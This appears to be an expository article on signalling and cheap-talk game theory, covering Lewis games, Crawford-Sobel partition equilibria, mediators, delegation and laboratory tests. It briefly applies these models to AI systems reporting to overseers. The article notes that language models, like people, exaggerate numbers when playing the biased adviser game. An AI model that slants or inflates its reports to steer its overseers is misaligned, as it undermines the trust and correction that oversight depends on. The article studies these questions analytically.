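# Communication when the sender knows more than the receiver: signalling, cheap talk and the trustworthiness of AI reports

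## Senders, receivers and what makes a message believable

A sender-receiver game models communication between two parties, one of whom knows something the other needs to know to act well. The philosopher David Lewis introduced such games in his book *Convention* (1969) to ask how signs come to have meaning. Economists developed similar models in the 1970s and 1980s to study job applicants, sellers and expert advisers, who know more than the people they deal with and may have reasons to mislead them. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) describes the framework's use in biology and anthropology, and researchers in AI safety now apply it to the reports that AI systems give to the people overseeing them. Across these fields, the receiver often cannot check a message before acting on it, and so has to judge it by what the sender stood to gain from sending it.

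### The order of play

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the general form of the game, which runs in a fixed order. Chance picks the *state*, the fact at issue, with probabilities that both parties know. The *sender* observes the state and chooses a *message*. The *receiver* sees the message, but not the state, and chooses an *action*. Both then receive payoffs, numbers that record how much each likes the result. Payoffs can depend on the state, the action and the message itself, though in many of these games the message affects payoffs only through the action it brings about.

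The receiver's probabilities before the message are the *prior*, and those after it the *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

A message therefore moves the receiver's beliefs only if the sender is likelier to send it in some states than in others.

The sender's strategy specifies a message for every state, and the receiver's strategy specifies an action for every message. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, together with the receiver's beliefs, such that neither party could gain by changing strategy alone. In *Lecture 4*, from a set of MIT lecture notes, Wolitzky (2024) breaks this into three conditions that can be checked separately. First, in each state the sender uses only messages that are best given how the receiver will respond. Second, after each message the receiver takes an action that is best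 given the posterior. Third, the posterior follows Bayes' rule for every message the sender uses. For a message the sender never uses, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the receiver may believe anything.

Lewis's example is the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston watches the British soldiers, who may stay home, set out by land or set out by sea, and hangs no lantern, one lantern or two in the belfry. Paul Revere sees the belfry and goes home, warns the countryside of an attack by land, or warns of one by sea. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, assume that the three states are equally likely and that the sexton and Revere each get a payoff of 8 if the action fits the state and nothing otherwise. Hanging no lantern is also a message. *Convention for One* (2026) makes the same point with a forgetful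 man's shopping list. If the note "CER" is not on the list, he can later infer that he still has cereal.

Suppose the sexton hangs no lantern for home, one for land and two for sea, and Revere acts accordingly. Both always get 8 and neither can do better. This is a *separating* equilibrium, in which different states lead to different messages, so Revere ends up certain of the truth. There are six such codes, one for each way of matching three signals to three states, and all six give the same payoffs. According to Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, this symmetry makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional, since the sender and receiver can swap the signals around in the same way and lose nothing. Lewis wanted this result, according to Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, because he was defending the idea of conventions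 of meaning against an attack by the philosopher W. V. Quine.

The same game has much worse equilibria. In a *pooling* equilibrium, the sexton hangs one lantern whatever the soldiers do. Revere learns nothing, chooses an action regardless of the belfry, and is right a third of the time, for an average payoff of about 2.7. As long as Revere ignores the belfry, the sexton gains nothing by hanging the lanterns differently. The sexton could equally well hang a random number each night. This is called *babbling*, where the messages vary but carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

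In a halfway case, called partial pooling, the sexton hangs no lantern if the soldiers stay home and one lantern for either kind of attack. When Revere sees one lantern, he gives land and sea a probability of one half each and picks, say, land. The pair then average about 5.3. The sexton gains nothing by hanging two lanterns when the soldiers come by sea, because Revere would interpret two lanterns, which the sexton never hangs in this equilibrium, exactly as he interprets one.

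### Sally and Rayco

The sexton and Revere want the same thing, so they only need to agree on a code. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, examine what a plain English sentence can communicate when interests may differ. A firm, Rayco, wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. The demanding job needs high ability. A low-ability person does the other job better, because a high-ability person gets bored and performs badly. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco initially considers high and low ability equally likely. Each cell gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's.

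| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Here Sally tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her. If she has low ability and claims otherwise, she gets a job she cannot cope with and a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Honest talk gives Sally 1.5 on average and Rayco 2. If Rayco heard nothing, it would play safe and give her the undemanding job, and the averages would be 0.5 for Sally and 1.5 for Rayco. Both sides therefore gain from a message that has no direct effect on payoffs and that nobody can verify. This works even though their payoffs differ, because Sally's preferred job changes with her ability in the same way that Rayco's does.

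In a second version of the example, with one number changed, the demanding job pays better and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Rayco believed her, a low-ability Sally would gain 1 by lying. She would therefore claim high ability whether or not she had it, and the claim would not change Rayco's estimate of the odds. With these payoffs, the demanding job is worth offering only if the probability that Sally is able is at least three quarters, so Rayco offers her the undemanding one. A low-ability Sally then gets 1, the same as if she had been honest. An able Sally gets 0 instead of 2, because a liar could make any claim she could. Rayco's payoff returns to 1.5.

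The two games differ in whether the sender's wish to be believed depends on the truth. Farrell and Rabin call Sally's ability "self-signaling" when she wants Rayco to think she has it if and only if she does. Wolitzky gives a formal test for full honesty in games where the receiver has a single best action in each state. To pass, the sender must, in every state, like the action that follows from the truth at least as much as the action that would follow from any other claim. The first table passes, since the truth pays the sender 2 rather than 0 in one state and 1 rather than 0 in the other. The second fails in the bottom row, where the truth pays 1 and the lie pays 2. Sobel gives the more general result that if the sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same order in every state, with no ties, then in equilibrium the receiver does the same thing whatever the message. In cases of partial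 conflict, which fall between the two tables, the sender wants to exaggerate only somewhat, and talk can still convey rough information.

Wolitzky describes an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh that shows why the proviso about ties matters. A seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller wants a sale however good or bad the goods are. The buyer can still believe the seller about which good is better, because either sale pays the same and the seller has no reason to lie about the comparison. This message raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Wolitzky is unsure how robust such equilibria are, since a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

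### Why babbling is always possible

Farrell and Rabin define *cheap talk* as costless, non-binding and unverifiable messages. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, including Sally's first one, where honest talk would suit everybody. Sobel proves this by supposing that the receiver sticks to the prior whatever the message. The same action is then best after every message. Since messages are also costless, the sender has no reason to prefer one to another and may as well choose without regard to the state. Messages chosen this way carry no information, so the receiver is right to ignore them.

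Most of the standard tools game theorists use to rule out implausible equilibria restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that no sender would send in equilibrium. Blume and colleagues explain that these tools don't help here, because a babbling sender can send every message some of the time, so no message is unexpected.

Farrell and Rabin nevertheless call the babbling equilibrium in Sally's first game "absurd". They grant that any code would work if Rayco understood it, so Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low. But Sally and Rayco already share a language. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Asking this gives Rayco good reason to doubt Sally in the second game but none in the first, where Rayco could ignore her only by failing to understand plain English.

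They admit that this is an appeal to introspection, but some evidence supports them, even for players who start without a common language. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups playing Lewis's game can quickly develop shared meanings without explicit agreement. Skyrms reports a proof about much simpler learners, who just become more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. With two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, they arrive at a perfect code with probability one. Both results depend on shared interests, so they don't apply to Sally's second game.

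People will not always say as much as their incentives allow. In another of Farrell and Rabin's games, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for the first task, for the second, or as a better-paid manager who decides for herself. The right task gives her 2 and Rayco 5, the wrong one gives her 1 and Rayco −2, and the manager's post gives each of them 3. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before Rayco hires her. But if she keeps quiet, Rayco expects 1.5 from either specific job and 3 from making her manager, so it makes her manager and she is better off. The revealing equilibrium lasts only if Rayco insists on interpreting "I won't tell you" as the name of one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin think she will stay silent, so Rayco doesn't get the information even though nobody has lied.

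### Four settings

So far Sally can only talk. Economists distinguish three other settings, and her second game comes out differently in each of them.

A *costly signal* is a message or act whose cost to the sender depends on what is true of the sender. Suppose Sally can take a course that costs her 0.5 if she is able and 1.5 if she is not, and Rayco gives the demanding job to anyone who has taken it. If Sally is able, she nets 1.5 with the course and 0 without it, so she takes it. If she is less able, she would net 0.5 with the course and 1 without it, so she doesn't. Rayco can therefore tell whether Sally is able, but an able Sally has to bear the cost of the course. Education is the costly signal in the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market (1973), and Smaldino gives the peacock's tail as the standard example in biology.

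With *verifiable evidence*, the sender can withhold a message but cannot forge it. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove by playing that she is at least as good as her performance, but cannot prove that she is no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. If an able Sally would have a test result that a less able Sally could not produce, she will show it, so Rayco can infer that she is less able if she shows none.

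*Commitment* means fixing a rule for what to reveal before learning the state, and being unable to change it afterwards. Economists call the resulting model Bayesian persuasion. Suppose Sally, who does not yet know her ability, hires a tester and tells the tester to report "high" whenever she is able and in one third of the cases when she is not. Rayco knows these instructions. When it hears "high", it puts the probability that she is able at three quarters, just enough for it to offer her the demanding job. Sally averages about 1.67, more than she would get if the tester always reported the truth. Rayco averages 1.5, the same as if it had heard nothing, so even a perfectly believable message can leave the receiver no better off.

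*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) fits three of the four settings into one model. The model varies whether the sender can misreport the state or only conceal it, and the probability that the message comes from a rule she announced in advance rather than one she chose privately after seeing the state. At probability zero, the model is cheap talk if the sender can misreport and verifiable disclosure if she can't. At probability one, with misreporting allowed, it is Bayesian persuasion. As this probability, the sender's degree of commitment, rises, a sender who can misreport conveys more information, because without commitment the receiver would ignore her. A sender who can only conceal conveys less, because commitment lets her withhold what she would otherwise have had to reveal.

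### An AI system as the sender

In the AI case, the sender is the system and the receiver is its overseer, whoever has to decide whether to rely on its work, correct it or shut it down. In Yachbes and Tardos (2026), *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, the AI agent observes the state, while the human knows only the prior and acts on the agent's signal. This assumes that the system knows the state, which is false whenever the system is mistaken. It also assumes that the system has something like preferences over what the overseer does. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) proposes treating these more as dispositions produced by training than as intentions, which is enough for the games because they use only a ranking of actions. Finally, the system's messages have to respond to incentives, as they do in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), where the sender learns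 by reinforcement which messages are rewarded. How far trained language models fit these assumptions is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about which setting describes them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses cheap talk, because a language model speaks after seeing the input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) favours Bayesian persuasion, on the grounds that training on human approval shapes the reporting rule in advance. The timing seems right, but Bayesian persuasion also requires the receiver to know the rule, and the overseer of a language model usually does not.

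## A biased adviser whose words cost nothing

Many advisers want the receiver to respond to the facts but lean a little in one direction. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this partial conflict in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Blume and colleagues, whose survey borrows the title, list later applications of the model to legislative debate, credit ratings and US Federal Reserve announcements.

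In the most common version of the model, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action a, also a number, and loses (a − θ)², so he wants the action to equal the state. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so she wants the action to exceed the state by b, her bias. Suppose she runs a project and knows what share of a fund it needs, while he decides what share it gets. If b is 0.04, she wants 4 percentage points more than the project needs. Both know b, and both want a larger grant when the need is greater. Because the losses are squared, both would much rather have several small errors than one big one.

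### Why full honesty fails

Suppose the receiver believed every report and granted exactly the amount reported. A sender whose project needs 0.50 would then report 0.54 and get what she wants. If the receiver, knowing her bias, subtracted 0.04 from every report, she would add 0.08. Whatever rule he uses to infer the state from her report, she does better by sending a report that leads him to infer a state 0.04 above the true one. Therefore, no equilibrium can reveal every state unless the bias is exactly zero.

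This argument works only if the sender can tell a small enough lie. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the receiver believed her, a sender in state 0 would claim 1/4, because the receiver's action would then be 1/16 from her ideal instead of 3/16. But with a bias of 1/8 or less, even the smallest lie would overshoot her ideal by at least as much as the truth falls short of it, so she would be honest. If the states were close enough together, she could tell a smaller lie and would again prefer it to the truth. When the state can be any number, the sender is credible only if her messages are too coarse to allow a small lie.

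### The length of the intervals

For any two actions that the receiver chooses in equilibrium, there is a state in which the sender likes them equally, because her ideal action lies halfway between them. She prefers the lower action in lower states and the higher action in higher states. The states that lead to a given action therefore form an unbroken interval. In this *partition equilibrium*, the receiver learns from her message only which interval the state is in.

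The number of intervals is finite. The midpoint between two neighbouring actions is b above the boundary between their intervals. The lower action is an average of states below that boundary, so it is at least b below the midpoint. The two actions must therefore be at least 2b apart, and only a finite number of actions with that spacing fit between 0 and 1.

To find the lengths, let x, y and z be three successive boundaries. If the receiver learns that the state is between x and y, his best action is the midpoint, (x + y)/2. If it is between y and z, his best action is (y + z)/2. In state y the sender wants y + b, and she must be indifferent between the two actions, since otherwise senders just on one side of the boundary would switch messages. So y + b has to lie halfway between them:

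y + b = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

which simplifies to

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1). This total must equal 1, so

L = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

L must be positive, which requires 2bN(N − 1) to be less than 1. Two intervals are therefore possible only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. At 1/4 or above there is only one interval, which contains every state, so the message conveys nothing. *Truthful AI Advisors*, which uses the game to test language models, gives maximums of 7, 4, 3 and 2 intervals for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

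Within an interval of length L, the average squared distance from the midpoint is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the receiver's expected loss is the sum of L³/12 over all the intervals. For babbling it is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The table shows the equilibrium with the most intervals for each bias.

| Bias | Interval lengths | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss |
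|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.0132 |
| 0.12 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0833 |

With a bias of 0.04, talk removes about 84% of the loss the receiver would have if the adviser's messages carried no information. With a bias of 0.12, it removes 58%, and the receiver learns only whether the project needs more than about a quarter of the fund.

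Messages about low states are more precise because the sender is tempted to exaggerate. Consider a sender with a bias of 0.04 whose project needs 0.50, just below the 0.51 boundary where the top interval begins. She wants 0.54. Her honest message gets her 0.345, which is 0.195 too little, and the message for the top interval would get her 0.755, which is 0.215 too much. She stays honest only because the top interval is so wide that claiming to be in it would leave her further from the amount she wants.

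### Vagueness instead of falsehood

The sender in this equilibrium can tell the truth every time, for instance by saying that the need is between 0.18 and 0.51. The receiver sets the grant equal to the average need given her message, so his grants average 0.5 whatever her bias, as they would if he saw the need himself. Her bias therefore reduces how much detail he can believe without getting her a larger grant on average.

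The sender's freedom to exaggerate hurts her too. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) explain in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that, because the receiver always chooses the average state given the message, her expected loss equals his plus b². With a bias of b = 0.04, she loses 0.0148. If she could commit in advance to reporting the exact state, she would lose only b², or 0.0016, about a ninth as much. Goltsman and colleagues show that no other reporting rule would serve her better.

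The model doesn't fix what words mean, so it doesn't determine whether the sender's words are literally false. Kartik and Sobel (2010), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, predict that senders will inflate their language and use only relatively high messages. A sender might say "0.9" whenever the state is in the top interval. A receiver who knows this habit will take "0.9" to mean that the state is somewhere in that interval, and so won't be deceived by the inflated number.

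A credulous receiver is easier to exploit, but he can lose less than a suspicious one. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) models a financial adviser whose client may be more or less strategically sophisticated. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a receiver who believed every number would always take the sender's ideal action and lose b². With a bias of 0.04, that loss is 0.0016, while a receiver who allows for her incentives loses 0.0132. His suspicion is justified, but it prevents her from conveying precise information. This comparison assumes that she responds fully to her incentives, but both people and language models tend to reveal more than the theory predicts when they play the game.

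### Which equilibrium to expect

The table shows only the most informative equilibrium for each bias, but an equilibrium also exists for every smaller number of intervals. With a bias of 0.04, the receiver loses 0.0833 with one interval (babbling), 0.0224 with two, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four. Moving from one interval to two therefore cuts the loss by about 73%, while adding the fourth cuts it by only 0.0003.

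Crawford and Sobel proved for a wider class of preferences that every number of intervals up to the maximum is possible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof, gave a counterexample and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. In the uniform case, the result follows directly from the formula for L, because if L is positive for some number of intervals, it is positive for any smaller number.

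Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals because, before the sender learns the state, both parties expect to do best in it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this argument compelling, since senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium is best. For example, if the bias is 0.04 and the state is 0.46, the sender prefers babbling, which leads to her ideal action of 0.50, to the equilibrium with four intervals, which leads to an action of 0.345.

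The standard methods for ruling out equilibria do not work on cheap talk, so in 1993 Farrell proposed a test that assumes the sender can always say something new and the receiver will understand it. A new message of the form "the state is in this set" is a *credible neologism* if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those whose state is in the set. An equilibrium fails the test if a credible neologism exists.

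This test rules out too much. With a bias of 0.12, the best equilibrium has actions of 0.13 and 0.63. Suppose the sender sends a new message, "the state is above 0.593". If the receiver believes her, he chooses the midpoint, about 0.797. In state 0.593 the sender wants 0.713, which is halfway between 0.63 and 0.797, so she prefers the new action in every higher state and an old one in every lower state. The new message is therefore credible, so the best equilibrium fails the test. Babbling also fails, because "the state is below 0.173" is credible there. Chen and colleagues report that in the uniform case, no equilibrium passes the test when more than one exists, and Sobel's 2007 lecture slides on cheap talk describe this as the typical outcome.

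Another problem with the new message is that Farrell's test holds the meaning of the old messages fixed, although a sensible receiver would revise it. If senders above 0.593 used the new message, the old message for the top interval would come only from states between 0.26 and 0.593, and the receiver would respond to it with 0.427 instead of 0.63. A sender in state 0.55, who wants 0.67, would then prefer the new message too, so its claim that the state is above 0.593 would no longer be true.

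Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test, which they call *no incentive to separate*. An equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest possible state likes her equilibrium action at least as much as the action she would get if she could prove her state. In the uniform case, proving that the state is 0 would get her an action of 0, which is b below her ideal. In equilibrium she gets L/2, the midpoint of the lowest interval, where L is the interval's length. She likes this at least as much as 0 if L/2 is at most 2b, so the equilibrium passes if L is at most 4b.

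An equilibrium meets this condition exactly when there is no room for another interval. If the lowest interval is longer than 4b, the formula for L shows that an equilibrium with one more interval exists. With a bias of 0.04, the limit is 0.16. The lowest interval has length 1 in the babbling equilibrium, 0.42 with two intervals and 0.173 with three, all above the limit. With four intervals its length is 0.01, so only the four-interval equilibrium meets the condition.

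The argument for the test is that the sender is tempted to overstate, so the receiver has little reason to doubt a sender who admits to the lowest state. Chen and colleagues also derive the test from small changes to the game. In one, there is a small chance that the sender is simply honest and an independent small chance that the receiver is credulous. In another, lying has a small cost. As these chances or costs shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain pass the test, but only if senders in higher states never send lower messages. The version with a lying cost also requires that the receiver's actions never fall as messages rise. Without such a restriction, the small chances of honesty and credulity do not rule out any equilibria in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions.

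*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result by a different method. Under the same kind of restriction, players who keep adjusting their strategies to each other's end up at a single informative equilibrium. The restriction is natural when messages are numbers and everyone knows the direction of the sender's bias, but it is less obvious what it would mean when messages are paragraphs of prose.

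Other cheap-talk games may lack this simple structure. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied games with finitely many states and actions and arbitrary payoffs. They proved that deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver a higher payoff than babbling is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The problem can be solved efficiently if the receiver has only two actions or if the number of states is fixed.

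### A mediator who garbles the message

A receiver who finds direct talk too vague can change how the sender's information reaches the decision. The table compares several arrangements at a bias of 0.2, where one direct message can at best separate the lowest tenth of states from the rest.

| Arrangement | Formula for the receiver's loss | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 1/12 | 0.0833 | 0.1233 |
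| One direct message | 1/48 + b² | 0.0608 | 0.1008 |
| Best mediator | b(1 − b)/3 | 0.0533 | 0.0933 |
| Sender decides | b² | 0.0400 | 0 |
| Sender decides, up to a cap of 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0293 | 0.0213 |

The mediator is a neutral third party who hears the sender in private and recommends an action, which the receiver can reject. Goltsman and colleagues proved that when the bias b is at most 1/2, no mediator can reduce the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3, and that an existing scheme by Andreas Blume and two co-authors reaches this limit.

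In the scheme for a bias of 0.2, the sender tells the mediator whether the state is above or below 0.2. If it is below, the mediator recommends 0.2. If it is above, the mediator recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16. The receiver follows either recommendation because each equals the average state given that he has heard it.

This random error makes the communication more informative. Without it, a report of "below 0.2" would lead to an action of 0.1. A sender in state 0.2, whose ideal is 0.4, would rather claim to be above the boundary and get 0.6. If the sender talks directly to the receiver, the boundary therefore has to fall to 0.1. With the mediator's errors, the low recommendation is sometimes given in high states, which raises the action that follows it from 0.1 to 0.2. The sender in state 0.2 is now indifferent between the two reports, so senders in lower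 states have no reason to lie. A mediator who only passed on or censored reports would add nothing, because the sender could do that herself.

The best mediator improves only modestly on direct talk, reducing the receiver's loss by 12% at a bias of 0.2 and by 3% at 0.04. For biases up to 1/8, the parties can do equally well without a mediator in two rounds of talk. In the first round, they send messages at the same time, and the combination serves as a coin toss that neither can rig. The result determines whether the sender then gives more detail about a high state. Goltsman and colleagues show that, for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator.

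The limit of 1/4 on the bias therefore applies to a single message. Longer conversations can convey some information up to a bias of about 0.35, and a mediator can help up to 1/2. Beyond that, even an arbitrator who can impose a decision can't use what the sender knows.

### Letting the sender decide

The receiver can also let the sender decide. The sender then chooses her ideal action in every state, which is always b higher than the receiver's ideal. The receiver loses b², but the decision makes full use of the sender's information. At a bias of 0.2 the loss is 0.04, about a third less than with one direct message.

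Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a receiver prefers letting the sender decide to relying on the sender's message, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the receiver's uncertainty. In the uniform case, the receiver's loss is b² if the sender decides. With one direct message, his loss is greater than b² whenever the message conveys anything. If the message conveys nothing, his loss is 1/12, which is greater than b² when the bias is below about 0.289, the standard deviation of the state. Letting the sender decide is therefore better than one direct message for every bias below that threshold.

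Capping the sender's choice improves on this. Goltsman and colleagues show that the best rule for the receiver, even among rules that use chance, is to let the sender choose any action up to 1 − b, where b is the sender's bias. With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8. The sender gets her ideal action when the state is below 0.6 and chooses 0.8 in every higher state, and the receiver's loss falls to 0.0293.

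Both arrangements require the receiver to keep his word. If the sender chooses 0.5, the receiver can work out that the state is 0.3 and will wish he could change the action. If he could, she would expect him to, and her choice would be only cheap talk. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto usually leaves the receiver worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

The receiver also has to know that the bias is small before he lets the sender decide. If he keeps the decision, he can always ignore what he hears, so his expected loss is never more than 1/12 (about 0.083), but this limit no longer holds once he gives the decision up. Suppose nine senders in ten have a bias of 0.1 and the tenth has a bias of 1. The average bias is 0.19, well below the threshold, but the expected loss from letting an unknown sender decide is 0.109, which is more than the receiver would lose by ignoring all of them.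 The rare sender accounts for more than nine tenths of this loss, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. If the receiver lets the sender decide but caps her choice at 0.9, the expected loss falls to 0.032, so a limit on what the sender may do can matter more than a good estimate of her average bias.

The receiver can also get better advice by letting the sender know less. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, Dessein's ranking reverses if the receiver can restrict the precision of the sender's information, even without seeing that information. Suppose the sender has a bias of 0.2 and can find out only whether the state is above or below 0.5. If the receiver believes her, he chooses 0.25 or 0.75. When the state is in the lower half, she expects it to be 0.25 and wants an action of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. Like the sender in Wolitzky's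 example with four states, she has no small lie available, so she tells the truth. The receiver's loss is only 1/48, or 0.021, less than in any arrangement in the table.

### Comparisons from a sender who always wants more

In Crawford and Sobel's game the sender knows a single number. If she knows several, she can, like the seller with two goods, make credible comparisons even when her bias is very large. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives the example of a professor who exaggerates so much that no employer would believe her praise of any one student. An employer can often still believe her when she ranks one student above another, because the ranking helps one student only by hurting the other.

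Suppose two students' abilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the professor has the same bias b about both. If she says which student is better, the employer estimates their abilities at 2/3 and 1/3. She can lie only by reversing the order. With squared losses, her loss is lower when she tells the truth, by 2/3 of the difference between the students' abilities. Her bias cancels out because she wants both estimates to be too high by the same amount. The employer's expected loss is 1/18 (about 0.056) per student, compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) if he hears nothing, and doesn't depend on the size of her bias.

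Longer rankings convey more information. With ten students the loss per student falls to about 0.015, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that as the number of students grows, a complete ranking becomes as good as full disclosure. Someone who comes 30th out of 100 is very likely to be close to the 70th percentile of ability. The result requires the students' abilities to be independent, because a ranking would not show the employer that the whole class was weaker than usual.

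Delegation offers no comparable benefit here. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a manager who knows about two projects and wants as much as possible for each. If her superior lets her make both decisions, she chooses the maximum for each, and her knowledge does not affect the outcome. If he keeps the decisions and asks her which project is better, he learns something useful.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, extend the result to any sender whose preferences over actions do not depend on the state, including one who always wants more on every dimension. Such a sender can always make some credible comparison. Wolitzky proves this in his lecture notes for a receiver whose best action is his estimate of the state. Suppose there are two issues and the possible states fill a square. A straight line runs through a point inside the square, and the sender says which side of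 it the state is on. She may do better by giving one answer than the other. If the line turns gradually through 180 degrees about that point, it returns to its original position with its two sides swapped, so her gain from giving the first answer instead of the second changes sign. At some angle in between, the gain must be zero, so she has no reason to lie.

Which comparison the receiver can believe depends on what the sender cares about. If she earns a higher commission on one product, a plain ranking is suspect. The receiver can adjust for this slant only if he knows it, because, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh explain, he can then work out how much she gains and loses on each dimension. In the 2007 model, a plain ranking remains credible when the asymmetries between issues are small, but often not when they are larger, for example when the employer already expects one student to be very good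 and the professor is tempted to promote the other. With enough independent issues, some will be similar enough for an honest comparison.

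## The adviser game played by people and by language models

Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that less information gets through as the sender's bias grows, and that messages reveal only the interval in which the true value lies. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of laboratory work support the first prediction but offer little or no support for the second. Human senders tend to add something to the true number, which tells the receiver more than the equilibrium predicts. Language models also tend to add to the true number.

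### Students with a known bias

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew the state from the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, all equally likely, and showed it only to the sender. The sender chose a number to send, or a set of numbers from which the computer picked one at random. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points for an action equal to the state and fewer the further off it was. The sender did best when the action exceeded the state by the bias, which both players knew. The points were worth money, and no two students played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

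Because the states are two apart, a sender with a bias of 0.5 cannot tell a small lie, so honesty is an equilibrium. With a bias of 1.2 or 2, the most informative equilibrium sorts the states into two groups, and with a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium. The table shows the correlations between states, messages and actions, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Each cell gives the equilibrium prediction, followed by the students' result.

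| Bias | Groups of states in equilibrium | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 / 9 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1, 3 / 5, 7, 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 / 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | all together | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, every correlation fell as the bias grew. But at each bias too large for full honesty, messages followed the state more closely than in equilibrium, and receivers followed the messages more closely too. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

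It did not always lead to better decisions. With biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions matched the states slightly less well than they would have in equilibrium. Some senders told the truth and others exaggerated, and a receiver could not tell which kind she had met. Some receivers therefore discounted honest messages, while others believed exaggerated ones.

With a bias of 4, the receivers lost money by trusting the messages. They averaged 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with the 29.5 that babbling would have given them. The messages still contained useful information, and the receivers' mistake was to discount them too little. When the message was "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. Given those frequencies, a receiver would have earned about 80 points on average by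 choosing 3, and about 70 by taking the message at face value.

Cai and Wang found no clear movement towards equilibrium in a session of 31 rounds, even though both players saw the true state after every round and could have learned from it. Minozzi and Woon (2016) studied a different game, in which two senders competed to influence one receiver and each sender's preferences were private. They found that senders exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

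### Why people reveal too much

People may simply dislike lying. The economist Uri Gneezy tested this in an influential experiment (2005, *Deception*). According to Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013, *Deception*), his subjects lied mainly when they gained a lot or the other person lost little. They were also less willing to take a selfish option when it required a lie than when they could get the same payoffs for both people without one.

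Battigalli and colleagues propose that guilt, a reluctance to let down someone who expects better, explains both results. Neither of the simplest theories does. The loss to the other person would not matter if people disliked every lie equally, and people who cared only about how the money was divided would not mind having to lie to get it.

The other main explanation is limited strategic reasoning, which doesn't require senders to dislike lying. Suppose the state is 3 and the bias is 4. A naive sender says "3". A sender who expects the receiver to believe her says "7", the action she wants. A receiver who expects that kind of sender subtracts 4 and chooses 3. A sender who expects the subtraction adds 8, or as much as the scale allows. Each player reasons one step further than they expect their opponent to. Because this reasoning starts from an honest message, the messages of people who take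 only a step or two still depend on the true state.

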